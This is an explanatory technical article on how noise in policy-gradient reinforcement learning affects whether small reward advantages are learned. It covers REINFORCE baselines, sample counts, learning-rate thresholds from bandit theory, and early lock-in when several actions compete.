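# Policy-gradient noise and whether reinforcement learning picks up behaviors with small reward advantages

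## How policy gradients reinforce behavior, and why the updates are noisy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, its environment or a grader returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it collects more reward. Policy-gradient methods, one branch of the field, directly adjust the probabilities of the system's actions. When an attempt scores better than usual, the algorithm makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and when it scores worse than usual, the algorithm makes them less likely. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, in 1992. Developers now use methods derived from it to train language models that have already learned to predict text.

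The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. In a language model, it is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An episode is one complete attempt, such as a game from first move to last. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes an episode for a language model as starting from a prompt, with each token of the response as an action and the whole reward arriving with the last token. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over every episode the policy could produce, weighted by each episode's probability.

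### The REINFORCE update

Call the adjustable numbers inside the policy θ, the probability of an episode e under the policy P(e), and its reward R(e). The expected reward is then

J = Σ P(e) R(e), summed over all episodes.

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Nobody can compute it by listing every episode, because there are far too many. A piece of calculus, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the log-derivative trick, gets around this. Since ∇P(e) equals P(e) ∇log P(e),

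∇J = Σ ∇P(e) R(e) = Σ P(e) R(e) ∇log P(e) = E[R ∇log P],

where E stands for the average over episodes that the policy itself generates. So the trainer can run the policy a few times, compute R ∇log P for each run, and average. There is a further simplification. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ and drop out, which leaves only the log-probabilities of the actions, usually written log π. The trainer needs no model of how the environment works.

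REINFORCE adds one more ingredient, a reference reward b called the baseline:

change in θ = α (R − b) ∇log π.

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The gradient ∇log π points in the direction that makes the sampled actions more likely. The factor R − b determines whether θ moves in that direction or against it, and how far.

Subtracting b looks as though it might distort the result. It does not, provided b does not depend on which response y the policy happened to sample:

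E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y)

= b ∇ Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The baseline does not change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. It can only change how widely individual updates scatter around that average.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a case that shows how much this scatter matters. There are two actions, and the better one always earns a reward of 1.0 while the worse one always earns 0.9. With b = 0, both rewards count as positive, so the algorithm reinforces whichever action it has just sampled. The policy wanders, with a mild drift toward the better action, and can settle on the worse one. With b = 0.95, the reward minus b is −0.05 for the worse action and +0.05 for the better one, so every update makes the better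 action more likely, even though the average update is the same as with b = 0.

The two-line proof assumes that the policy being trained also generated the samples. In large training systems, as Han and Hu explain, one program often generates the responses and another trains on them, and their copies of the policy differ slightly. Engineers correct for the mismatch by reweighting each sample with a ratio of probabilities, which they cap to keep it from growing too large. With the cap, the baseline term no longer cancels exactly, and the average update can shift.

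### The true advantage and the number that stands in for it

For a choice between two actions, the update has a very short form. Let a single number w, the logit, set the probability p of taking the first action, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Let y be 1 when the policy takes that action and 0 when it takes the other. Williams showed that ∇log π is then just y − p, so that

change in w = α (R − b)(y − p).

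Now write Δ for the true reward advantage, the difference in expected reward between episodes with the first action and episodes without it. Averaging the update over both actions, with a baseline fixed in advance, gives

average change in w = α p(1 − p) Δ.

The baseline has vanished, as it should. What remains is positive whenever Δ is positive, however small Δ may be.

The advantage of an action is its expected reward minus the policy's average expected reward from the same starting point. If the policy shows a behavior with probability p, the advantage is (1 − p)Δ for episodes with the behavior and −pΔ for episodes without it. The trainer never observes Δ and has only the advantage estimate R − b, computed from the reward of one episode. This estimate can differ greatly from the true advantage.

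Suppose a language model solving math problems gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rereads its work in 20 percent of its responses, and rereading raises its success rate from 50 to 51 percent. Then Δ is 0.01, the average reward is 0.502, and the true advantage of a response with rereading is 0.008. With the average reward as the baseline, a response with rereading gets an advantage estimate of +0.498 if the answer is right and −0.502 if it is wrong. Both estimates are about sixty times as large as the true advantage in magnitude, and the estimate has the wrong sign 49 percent of the time.

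### Where the noise comes from

Williams listed three sources of randomness: the input from the environment, the policy's output, and the reward for that input and output. All three are present in language-model training. Prompts vary in difficulty, so a response to an easy one scores well whatever habits it displays. The model samples its tokens at random, so the same prompt yields different responses. The environment may also return different rewards for the same response, as when a program the model writes depends on a web service that sometimes fails.

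Graders add errors of their own. In training on human preferences, the reward usually comes from a second model trained to imitate people's judgments. Lambert describes such reward models as proxies for the true objective, and the data behind them as comparatively noisy. If a grader's errors are randomly too high or too low, they add noise to the rewards without changing the average. Consistent errors become part of the signal. If the grader consistently overrates a confident tone, for example, confidence has a positive Δ under the training reward, and more data will only make the policy more confident.

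For a minor habit, the largest source of noise is often the rest of the episode. A response of a thousand tokens may contain one moment of rereading, a good choice of method, a slip in arithmetic and a badly formatted answer, but the whole response is scored with a single number. REINFORCE multiplies every token's gradient by that number, so if the slip ruins the answer, the algorithm discourages the rereading too. Williams remarked that the version for multi-step episodes was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before.

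Lambert notes that rewards that are mostly zeros and ones add to the noise, because samples do not cluster around their mean. For a pass-or-fail reward with a 50 percent pass rate, the standard deviation σ is 0.5, which is fifty times Δ in the rereading example.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language models for long tasks, gives a formula relating noise in the reward to noise in the update. When the baseline equals the average reward for the situation, the variance of the update is the average squared length of ∇log π multiplied by the variance of the reward around that baseline. The derivation assumes that the gradient and the reward are uncorrelated. If this were strictly true, the policy would have nothing to learn, because the policy gradient follows the correlation between the two. The approximation is most accurate when the behavior explains almost none of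 the reward, which is the case of interest here.

A good baseline removes the reward differences between easy and hard prompts, but not those among responses to the same prompt, because the baseline must not depend on the response.

### Batches, critics and groups

The simplest way to reduce noise is to average each update over a batch of B episodes, where B is the batch size. Averaging partly cancels chance differences but preserves the contribution of Δ.

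A critic is a learned model that predicts the reward still to come from a given point in an episode, and the trainer uses this prediction as the baseline. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, usually trains a critic alongside the policy. Because a critic can make a separate prediction for each token, it can help somewhat to distinguish the rereading from the arithmetic slip, to the extent that its predictions are accurate. PPO also takes a few update steps on each batch, and it stops pushing an action's probability further once that probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value at the start of the batch.

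Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it compares each response only with others in the group. Every token in a response receives the same advantage estimate. Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how tiny reward differences affect the update.

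The group average includes the reward of the response being judged, which breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the sample. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that breaking this rule can bias the gradient and lead the policy to a poor result, but here it is harmless. Han and Hu show that the group average only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, compared with a baseline made from the other responses alone. The direction stays the same, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

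### Four unlucky episodes

In a small example, a policy chooses between two actions that each earn a reward of 1 or 0. Action A earns 1 with probability 0.55 and action B with probability 0.50, so Δ is 0.05 in favor of A. The policy starts with no preference, so w = 0 and the probability of choosing A is p = 0.5. The learning rate is 1, and the batch is a single group of four episodes. The baseline is the group's average reward, and the update does not divide by the spread of the rewards.

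Suppose the policy samples A twice and B twice. One A episode fails and the other three episodes succeed, so the average reward is 0.75.

| Episode | Reward | Advantage estimate (R − b) | y − p | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.75 | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| B | 1 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| B | 1 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

The products average −0.125, so w falls from 0 to −0.125 and the probability of choosing A drops from 50 to about 46.9 percent. The algorithm worked correctly but reinforced B, the worse action, because B did better in these four episodes.

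The average step from this starting point is p(1 − p)Δ times the group factor of 3/4, or about +0.0094. The unlucky batch moved w thirteen times as far in the opposite direction.

Such batches are common. Among batches with two episodes of each action, B comes out ahead 28 percent of the time and A 35 percent. In the remaining 37 percent, they tie and the policy does not change. The whole effect of A being the better action is that it comes out ahead 7 percentage points more often than B.

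Each update may therefore point the wrong way, but the updates are always biased toward the better behavior. Whether this bias outweighs the noise matters for predicting which habits AI systems acquire in training.

Noise can make a learner settle permanently on the worse action, even when its average update favors the better one at every step. Williams pointed to a case where mathematicians had already shown this, a close relative of the example above with two actions, rewards of 0 and 1, and no baseline. That learner always settles on one action for good, and there is always some chance that it is the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two barriers, with a slight tilt toward one of them. The walk stops at whichever barrier it reaches first, and a run of bad luck can carry it to the wrong one before the luck evens out. Williams conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms in general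 share this risk, and that it is typically small. His paper gave no formula for how the risk grows as Δ shrinks.

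## Two actions with slightly different rewards: how many samples learning takes

Williams's two-action policy is simple enough that we can work out by hand how many episodes it needs to learn a small reward advantage. The policy's logit z is the log-odds of the better action, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that action. It is 0 when p is 50 percent and about −4.6 when p is 1 percent. The better action's average reward is higher by Δ, and each action's rewards vary around their average with standard deviation σ. Each update averages over B episodes and has learning rate η, which corresponds to α above.

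### Signal and noise in the updates

A single episode contributes η(R − b)(y − p), and the average, as before, is

average change in z = ηΔp(1 − p).

Now for the scatter around that average. Let the baseline b equal the average reward. Because Δ is much smaller than σ, the difference R − b is then almost pure noise, and its square averages about σ² whichever action the policy took. The factor (y − p)² equals (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages out to p(1 − p). Averaging B independent episodes divides the variance by B, so

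variance of the change in z ≈ η²σ²p(1 − p)/B.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an update is its average change divided by the standard deviation of that change:

SNR of one update = (Δ/σ)√(Bp(1 − p)).

The learning rate has cancelled, because it stretches signal and noise equally.

Over N episodes the trainer makes N/B updates. The average movement grows in proportion to the number of updates, while independent noise grows only as its square root. The result is

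SNR after N episodes = (Δ/σ)√(Np(1 − p)).

The batch size also cancels, so forty batches of 1,000 episodes give as much evidence about the two actions as 40,000 single-episode updates. This assumes that p changes little along the way, since both the signal and the noise depend on p.

At an SNR of 2, z has moved in the right direction with a probability of about 98 percent. Solving for N gives

N ≈ 4σ²/(Δ²p(1 − p)).

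In the rereading example, Δ was 0.01 and σ was 0.5. If the model rereads its work half the time, reaching an SNR of 2 takes about 40,000 episodes. If it rereads 1 percent of the time, reaching the same SNR takes about 1 million episodes, because most episodes contain no rereading and so provide little information about its value. Halving Δ would quadruple both numbers.

A single update is mostly noise. With B = 1,024 and p = 0.5, one update has an SNR of 0.32 and goes in the right direction about 63 percent of the time. At p = 0.01, a batch of the same size contains only about ten episodes with rereading, so the SNR falls to 0.06 and the update goes in the right direction only 52 or 53 percent of the time.

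### Could a cleverer method find out sooner?

Statisticians study the same question under the name of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and each arm pays random rewards from its own fixed distribution. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved a lower bound on the samples needed to tell two arms apart. If the rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, any method that picks the better arm with an error probability of at most δ needs on average at least

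(8σ²/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ)) samples.

For the rereading numbers and an error probability of 2.3 percent, which corresponds to an SNR of 2, the bound comes to about 58,000 samples. It applies to methods that must decide when to stop and must be reliable whatever the size of the gap. The figure of 40,000 above is lower, but it assumes that someone who already knew Δ fixed the number of episodes in advance. A learner that knows both average rewards, and only has to find out which arm has which, can need even fewer samples. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1945 sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald that stops after about (2σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ) samples, or 19,000 here. All three counts grow in proportion to σ²/Δ².

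While p stays fixed, the sum of the policy-gradient updates has the same SNR as a direct comparison of the two actions' average rewards, so the policy gradient uses the sampled rewards efficiently. At p = 0.01 it needs more episodes than an experimenter, who could sample both actions equally often and finish after 40,000, because the policy samples actions according to its current probabilities and so rarely samples one of them.

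A better analysis of the rewards would not remove this handicap. A lemma in the same paper implies that even a learner that already knows the common action's expected reward exactly must try the rare action at least (2σ²/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ)) times on average. That is about 14,500 tries, or 1.45 million episodes if the behavior appears in 1 percent of them, and the learner can reduce the number of episodes only by producing the behavior more often.

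### Acting on the advantage

Training can move z in the right direction while changing the policy's behavior only slightly. With p = 0.5, η = 1 and B = 1,024, the 40,000 episodes provide 39 updates, which together raise z by about 0.1 on average and take p from 50 to 52.4 percent.

To estimate how long the better action needs to take over, leave out the noise. Each update raises z by ηΔp(1 − p), and a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

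growth of p per update = ηΔp²(1 − p)².

While p is small, its expected increase per update is close to ηΔp². Starting from a small probability p₀, the better action needs on the order of 1/(ηΔp₀) updates to become common. Growth is slow both because the policy seldom samples the action and because a given rise in log-odds adds little to a small probability. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, found a similar dependence in a noise-free model with any number of actions, where the guaranteed rate of improvement is proportional to the square of the best action's probability.

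For Δ = 0.01 and η = 1, integrating the growth formula gives these times:

| Growth in the probability of the better action | Updates |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 percent | 5,140 |
| From 2 to 10 percent | 4,350 |
| From 10 to 50 percent | 1,330 |

The whole climb takes about 10,800 updates, or 11 million episodes at B = 1,024, which is eleven times as many as it took to get the direction right. The first percentage point takes almost half of that time, so during training the behavior would seem stuck at a low level and then spread quickly. A climb from 0.1 percent would take about 101,000 updates.

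A higher learning rate shortens these times in proportion, but it also makes each noisy step larger. If the rate is high enough, the noise changes p before the signal has time to accumulate. By the time the SNR reaches 2, the signal alone should have moved z by 4ησ²/(BΔ). With η = 1, that is the 0.1 above for B = 1,024, but 100 for B = 1, which is too large to treat as a small change. Long before the SNR reached 2 in that case, noise would have moved the policy far from 50 percent, possibly toward the worse action.

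### A threshold for the learning rate

Until recently, it was unclear how high the learning rate could safely go. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues gave a nearly complete answer for two actions in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (2025). They studied the simplest version of the method, with one episode per update, no baseline, and rewards between −1 and 1.

Their policy has a separate logit for each action. The two logits start at zero and remain equal and opposite, θ and −θ, so the log-odds of the better action are 2θ. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) accordingly gives the drift of the difference between the logits as 2ηΔp(1 − p), twice the rate for a single logit. A learning rate of 0.1 with two logits is therefore equivalent to 0.2 with one. The learning rates in the rest of this discussion of Baudry and colleagues are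 for two logits.

Their measure of success is regret, the total reward a learner loses by not always taking the best action. With two actions, the expected regret over T episodes is Δ times the expected sum of 1 − p. A policy that never learned and stayed at 50 percent would have a regret of ΔT/2. With logarithmic regret, mistakes become so rare that each doubling of the training length adds only a fixed amount of regret. Polynomial regret grows as a power of T, such as √T, so each doubling adds more than the last.

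Baudry and colleagues begin by splitting the probability of a mistake:

1 − p = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)².

Each update raises θ by ηΔp(1 − p) on average, so the sum of the p(1 − p) pieces can be read off from how far θ has risen by the end. The regret becomes

regret = E[final θ]/η + Δ E[sum of (1 − p)²].

They call E[final θ]/η the post-convergence term. It grows only logarithmically at any learning rate, because the odds in favor of the better action, e^(2θ), rise by at most a fixed amount per episode on average, so θ rises at most like half the logarithm of T. The other term, the failure regret, becomes large only when the policy spends long stretches rarely taking the better action, and whether that happens depends on the learning rate.

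To control the failure regret, they follow the odds against the better action, x = (1 − p)/p, which start at 1. The signal pushes x down. Noise pushes its average up, because x depends exponentially on θ: an unlucky step adds more to x than a lucky step of the same size takes away. Putting the two effects together, x falls in an average episode by at least

2η(1 − p)²(Δ − ηC),

where C is a number slightly above 1 when η is small. If ηC is less than Δ, x falls on average in every episode. It cannot fall below zero, so all these average falls together come to at most 1, however long the training lasts. This caps the sum of (1 − p)² and gives the theorem

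regret ≤ log(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) + Δ/(2η(Δ − ηC)).

For Δ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 20,000 episodes, the bound on the expected reward lost is about 81. A policy that kept choosing each action 50 percent of the time would lose 1,000.

Mei and colleagues published an earlier guarantee of logarithmic regret in 2023, which required a learning rate on the order of Δ². Baudry and colleagues found a gap in the proof and repaired it for two actions. Their own theorem allows learning rates roughly 100/Δ times as large.

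### Unlucky streaks

Baudry and colleagues use a bandit problem to show that regret can be polynomial above the threshold. The better action gives a reward of +1 or −1, with mean Δ, and the worse action always gives 0. Without a baseline, a reward of 0 leaves the logits unchanged, so the policy changes only when it samples the better action. Suppose early bad luck pushes the probability of that action down to 1/(2T). Then there is at least an even chance that the policy never samples it again, losing Δ on average in each remaining episode. This is early lock-in, in which chance results early in training make one action so dominant that the policy hardly samples the alternative again.

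How likely is a streak that bad? Their construction begins with a short run of nothing but −1 rewards, which makes p small, so that every later draw of the better action moves θ by nearly the full learning rate. There follows a longer run whose rewards average −Δ instead of +Δ, with the losses never outnumbered by the wins. Each draw in this run lowers θ by about ηΔ, so it takes about log(2T)/(2ηΔ) draws for p to reach 1/(2T). Each further draw makes it less likely, by a factor of about e^(−2Δ²), that the average has stayed this far below the truth. Multiplying these factors together and leaving out smaller terms, the probability of the whole streak is about

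(2T)^(−Δ/η).

With Δ = 0.1 and 20,000 episodes again, a bad run of about 106 draws is enough at a learning rate of 0.5, and its probability by this formula is about 12 percent. At a learning rate of 0.05, the bad run must last about 1,060 draws, and the probability is below one in a billion. At a learning rate above 10.6, a single reward of −1 at the start can be enough.

A streak like this loses about ΔT in reward, so the regret grows roughly as T^(1 − Δ/η). If η is below Δ, the exponent is negative, and longer training reduces the probability of these streaks faster than it increases the reward they lose. If η is twice Δ, the regret grows like √T, and if η is five times Δ, it grows like T^0.8. The exact threshold in this lower bound is half the logarithm of 1 + 2Δ/(1 − Δ), which is 0.1003 for Δ = 0.1. The guarantee of logarithmic regret holds for learning rates up to about 0.094, so only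 a narrow range around Δ remains unsettled.

### What the simulations found

Baudry and colleagues then ran the algorithm 10,000 times at each of four learning rates. Both actions gave a reward of +1 or −1, with an average of 0.1 for the better action and 0 for the other. They counted a run as failed if it did worse than choosing at random does on average. The table gives the percentage of failed runs.

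| Episodes | η = Δ/2 | η = Δ | η = 2Δ | η = 5Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 17.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 15.5 |

At the lowest learning rate, failures nearly disappear as training goes on, but at the highest, training four times as long corrects only about a fifth of the failed runs.

These figures also allow a rough check of Baudry and colleagues' conjecture that on hard problems the average of (1 − p)² shrinks with time t as t^(−Δ/η). If the share of failed runs follows the same rule, going from 5,000 to 20,000 episodes should multiply it by 4^(−Δ/η). Multiplying the top row of the table by this factor gives predicted failure rates of 0.04, 0.6, 3.8 and 15.1 percent, very close to the bottom row.

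Failures became steadily more common as the learning rate η rose, with no sudden jump at η = Δ. Baudry and colleagues report that learning rates at the threshold performed well. The threshold separates different kinds of long-run growth, so the difference between 0.9Δ and 1.1Δ may be hard to see in a run of fixed length. Most runs either converged on the better action or kept mostly to the worse one until the end, so an average over runs can misrepresent nearly all of them.

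### Whether lock-in is permanent

Mei and colleagues proved in 2024 that, on a bandit with a single best action, a softmax policy (one whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its logits) converges to that action at any constant learning rate. Williams's conjecture about permanent lock-in was therefore too pessimistic for this case. Walton had suspected in 2020 that too high a learning rate would keep the policy from ever converging.

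Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved convergence for a continuous-time version of the problem, in which the noise in each short interval is far larger than the signal. For two actions, the formulas for z show why. When the better action becomes rare, the average movement toward it and the variance both shrink with p(1 − p), so the policy changes more slowly but the ratio between the two stays the same. Williams's walk could end at the wrong one of its two barriers, but a softmax policy has no barriers because p never reaches zero. Its walk never stops, so the steady tilt toward the better action eventually takes it there.

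Recovery from lock-in can take so long that training ends first, which makes the lock-in permanent in practice. If bad luck lowers p to 1 in 10,000, then with Δ = 0.01 and a one-logit learning rate of 1, noise-free recovery takes about a million updates.

### What a batch changes

Baudry and colleagues derived their learning-rate threshold for rewards that can vary across the whole range from −1 to 1. Less noise allows a higher rate. They note that if the averages of the squared reward and its higher powers are at most s², the threshold rises to about Δ/s². For a reward of 0 or 1 with a 50 percent success rate, subtracting the average reward as a baseline lowers s² from 0.5 to 0.25, which doubles the tolerable learning rate. Jia and Ouyang derived a threshold that depends explicitly on the noise variance σ², and for two equally noisy actions it is Δ/σ².

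Averaging over a batch of B episodes should raise the threshold further, to the order of BΔ/σ². This is not a published result but is derived from published proofs, which cover one episode per update or continuous time. The episodes in a batch are independent once the policy is fixed, so a batch multiplies the odds against the better action, on average, by B identical factors. Each factor equals the one a single episode would produce at a learning rate of η/B. If η/B is below Δ/σ², each factor is below 1, so the odds against the better action fall on average. Jia and Ouyang's formula gives the same scaling, since averaging B episodes replaces σ² with σ²/B.

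For Δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the two-logit threshold is 0.04 with one episode per update and about 41 with 1,024. In the one-logit form, these become 0.08 and 82. The learning rate of 1 in the takeover example was therefore far too high for single episodes and well below the threshold for a batch of 1,024.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the danger itself. In the one-logit form, the ratio of the average change in z to its variance is BΔ/(ησ²), whatever the value of p. For a random walk with small steps and a constant ratio of this kind, a standard formula gives the probability of ever falling a distance L below the starting point:

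probability ≈ exp(−2BΔL/(ησ²)).

If the policy starts at p = 0.5 with η = 1, the chance that the better action's probability ever drops to 1 percent is about 69 percent with one episode per update, about 5 percent with eight, and less than one in 100,000 with 32. The episodes are of the same quality in all three cases, and larger batches help only because they keep a few episodes from changing the policy too much.

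Raising B at a fixed learning rate η leaves the number of updates to takeover unchanged, so the number of episodes rises in proportion to B. Raising η in proportion to B keeps the number of episodes the same, but it also restores the original risk, because both the risk and the episode count depend on the ratio η/B. A larger batch therefore makes learning safer only if η rises by a smaller factor than B.

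### Choosing a learning rate without knowing Δ

When Δ is unknown, Baudry and colleagues suggest setting the learning rate η to √(log(T)/T), which depends only on the planned length of training, T. For 20,000 single episodes, this gives about 0.022. This choice keeps the regret within the order of √(T log T) for every gap, but learning is slow when the gap is large enough to permit a higher rate. With more than two actions, the safe rate can be even lower, and is of order Δ² in the guarantees in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026).

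A developer training a language model cannot tune the learning rate to any one habit, because the same setting applies to thousands of them with different advantages. It is then more useful to turn the threshold around and ask which advantages a given setting can reliably pick up. In the one-logit form, the dividing line is

Δ = ησ²/(2B).

With η = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.125 for single episodes and about 0.00012 for batches of 1,024. Rereading has an advantage of 0.01, which is well below the threshold for single episodes but about eighty times the threshold for the large batch. These numbers apply only loosely to a real model, because its behaviors share parameters and its optimizer usually rescales each step.

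A habit whose advantage is above the line may still spread slowly. At B = 1,024, an advantage of 0.001 is eight times the line, so noise is unlikely to drive the habit out. But if the habit starts in 1 percent of episodes, it needs about 108,000 updates to reach half of them, and the developer may stop training long before that.

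## Several actions, two nearly equal: when early luck picks the winner

With two actions, the average update always makes the better one more likely, so only noise can make it less likely. Most policies choose among many actions, most of them bad. With three or more actions, even the average update can widen a slightly worse action's lead over the best one. Lattimore built a bandit problem where this happens so often that policy gradient needs a learning rate on the order of Δ², rather than Δ, to work well.

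### One best action, one near miss and many failures

In Lattimore's problem, the best action has an average reward of 1, the second-best averages 1 − Δ, and every other action gives 0. The rewards of the two good actions have a standard deviation of 1. The policy is a softmax with one logit per action, and all the logits start at zero. In this example, Δ = 0.01 and there are 100 actions, so each action starts with a probability of 1 percent.

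On average, an update changes the logit of an action by

η × (probability of the action) × (its average reward − the policy's average reward).

The probability appears because the policy can only reinforce an action it samples. At the start, nearly every attempt fails and the policy's average reward is about 0.02, so both good actions earn far more than average. Both logits rise, and the logit of the more common action rises faster.

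Write π₁ and π₂ for the probabilities of the best and second-best actions, θ₁ and θ₂ for their logits, and R for the policy's shortfall, which is the best action's average reward minus the policy's. Subtracting one average change from the other gives

average change in θ₁ − θ₂ = η[π₂Δ + (π₁ − π₂)R].

The first term in the brackets comes from the true advantage of the best action. The second favors whichever of the two is already more common, and its strength depends on R, which is close to 1 while most attempts fail. The best action gains on its rival only if

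π₁/π₂ > 1 − Δ/R.

At the start of training, the best action must therefore be at least 99 percent as common as the second-best to gain on it, on average. Suppose a few unlucky rewards put θ₂ ahead of θ₁ by 0.05. The second-best action is then 5 percent more common, and the pull toward it from being more common is nearly five times as strong as the pull toward the best action from its true advantage. The second-best action's lead will keep growing, on average, even without more bad luck.

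With only two actions, R is π₂Δ, and the bracketed expression reduces to the familiar 2π₁π₂Δ, which is never negative. A baseline does not remove the problem, because it leaves the average update unchanged. Jia and Ouyang derive the same equations as Lattimore from a version of the method with a learned baseline.

### How a chance lead grows

While the bad actions still hold most of the probability, a small lead grows in proportion to the probability of the good actions themselves. Let g be the factor by which that probability has grown since the start. Solving the equations for small leads gives

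average lead of the best action = Δ(g − 1),

standard deviation of the lead = √(η(g² − 1)).

With a learning rate of 0.01, by the time the good actions are ten times as common as at the start, the best action leads by 0.09 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Lattimore's rough solution gives twice this average lead because he rounds one term up.

As g grows, the ratio of the average lead to its standard deviation settles at Δ/√η. In the two-action problem, more episodes at a given p always improved the signal-to-noise ratio, but here they do not, because growth amplifies the old noise as much as the signal. The earliest noise matters most because all the later growth multiplies it. Three quarters of the final variance, measured relative to g², arises while the good actions first double in probability.

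Once one good action is about three times as likely as the other, it gets nearly all the further gains, and the other's logit stops rising. By the time the bad actions have almost disappeared, one of the two good actions has nearly all the probability. From then on, the problem is effectively a choice between those two, but the best action may start with a tiny probability.

The ratio Δ/√η estimates how often the worse action pulls ahead. The last column shows roughly how many episodes the policy needs to eliminate the bad actions, calculated as the number of actions divided by η.

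| Learning rate | Chance that the second-best action pulls ahead | Episodes to clear out the bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 percent | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 38 percent | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 16 percent | 1 million |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 percent | 10 million |

A learning rate of 0.01 is about the upper limit for the two-action problem with this much noise. With 98 failing actions added, the choice between the top two at that rate is nearly random. The learning rate must fall to 0.0001, up to a constant factor, before the true advantage has a real influence, and learning then takes a hundred times as long.

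### The theorem and its conditions

Lattimore proved this for a continuous-time model of policy gradient, in which rewards arrive as a steady stream with random fluctuations. Let n be the horizon, meaning the length of the run, and k the number of actions. If

k ≥ C log(n/Δ) and CΔ² ≤ η ≤ c/k,

then the expected regret is at least a constant times nΔ. C is a large constant and c a small one, and the theorem does not give their values. Lattimore set the upper limit on η only to shorten the proof.

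A policy that always chose the second-best action would have a regret of exactly nΔ. By the theorem, policy gradient improves on that policy by no more than a constant factor over the whole run. In the typical bad case in the proof, the best action's probability has dropped to 1/n or less by the time the bad actions are gone. It then has at most a 50 percent chance of climbing back to one half before the run ends.

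The first condition requires many bad actions. As the policy stops choosing them, its updates depend more on the difference in reward between the two good actions, which adds some signal in favor of the better one. This signal is too small to reverse a lead that noise has already created when there are many bad actions, but it matters from the start when there is only one. Lattimore believes that the theorem fails for three actions, and simulations partly support him.

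He also believes, but has not proved, that the continuous-time model closely approximates the ordinary algorithm. As a check, he ran the ordinary algorithm on his problem 40 times at each of six learning rates, with Δ = 0.002, and reports the same behavior.

An upper bound nearly matches the theorem. If η is at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)), the regret is of order k log(k) log(n)/η, which grows far more slowly than n. This limit on η differs from the theorem's Δ² only by a logarithmic factor and constants, but these matter in practice. For Δ = 0.01 and a million episodes, the learning rate must be below about 0.0000004. At that rate, an algorithm with 100 actions would need more than 200 million episodes to eliminate the bad ones, so the guarantee is useless for a run of a million episodes.

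Lattimore carried the upper bound over to the ordinary algorithm in his second paper of 2026. There the learning rate may be at most

Δ²/(120 Δ_max log(nk)),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and a worse one and Δ_max is the largest. This version also allows several actions to tie for best. The dependence on Δ_max fits the mechanism: the worse the bad actions are, the larger R is at the start, and the more strongly it amplifies a chance lead. If all the worse actions fall short by the same Δ, the limit is of order Δ again, apart from the logarithm. For the general case, Lattimore writes that the square could disappear only if policy gradient behaved peculiarly better in ordinary time than in continuous time.

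Averaging over batches helps here as it did with two actions. Extending the estimate above to batches of B episodes raises the limit on η from order Δ² to order BΔ², though no published theorem covers this extension. For example, a model might have two methods for solving a math problem that start out equally rare, one succeeding 51 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, while everything else it tries fails. With a batch of 1,024 and a learning rate of 1, the slightly worse method pulls ahead in about 26 percent of runs. With the same settings in the two-action problem, the better action was extremely unlikely ever to become rare. Making the batch ten times as large, or the learning rate a tenth as high, reduces the 26 percent to about 2 percent.

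A model that settles on the worse method loses very little reward. It solves 50 percent of its problems instead of 51, and its reward curve looks like that of any successful run. The curve doesn't show which of two nearly equivalent habits the model has acquired, even if one of them would help slightly toward many other goals.

### Certain to converge, but with no deadline

All of this seems to conflict with *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which proves convergence at any constant learning rate for any number of actions, provided that no two actions have the same average reward.

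The argument begins with the factor 1 − π in the update. When an action's probability π is close to 1, sampling it again hardly changes its logit, so the policy commits to it ever more slowly. The remaining probability cannot shrink faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of episodes so far. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the policy keeps sampling at least two actions forever.

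Suppose the best action were not among the actions sampled infinitely often. Its logit would then stay within finite bounds. The worst of the actions sampled infinitely often would eventually be below the policy's average reward, so its logit could not rise forever, and its probability would never exceed some fixed multiple of the best action's probability. But the policy samples this worst action infinitely often, so it must also sample the best action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. A further step shows that the best action's logit then outgrows all the others.

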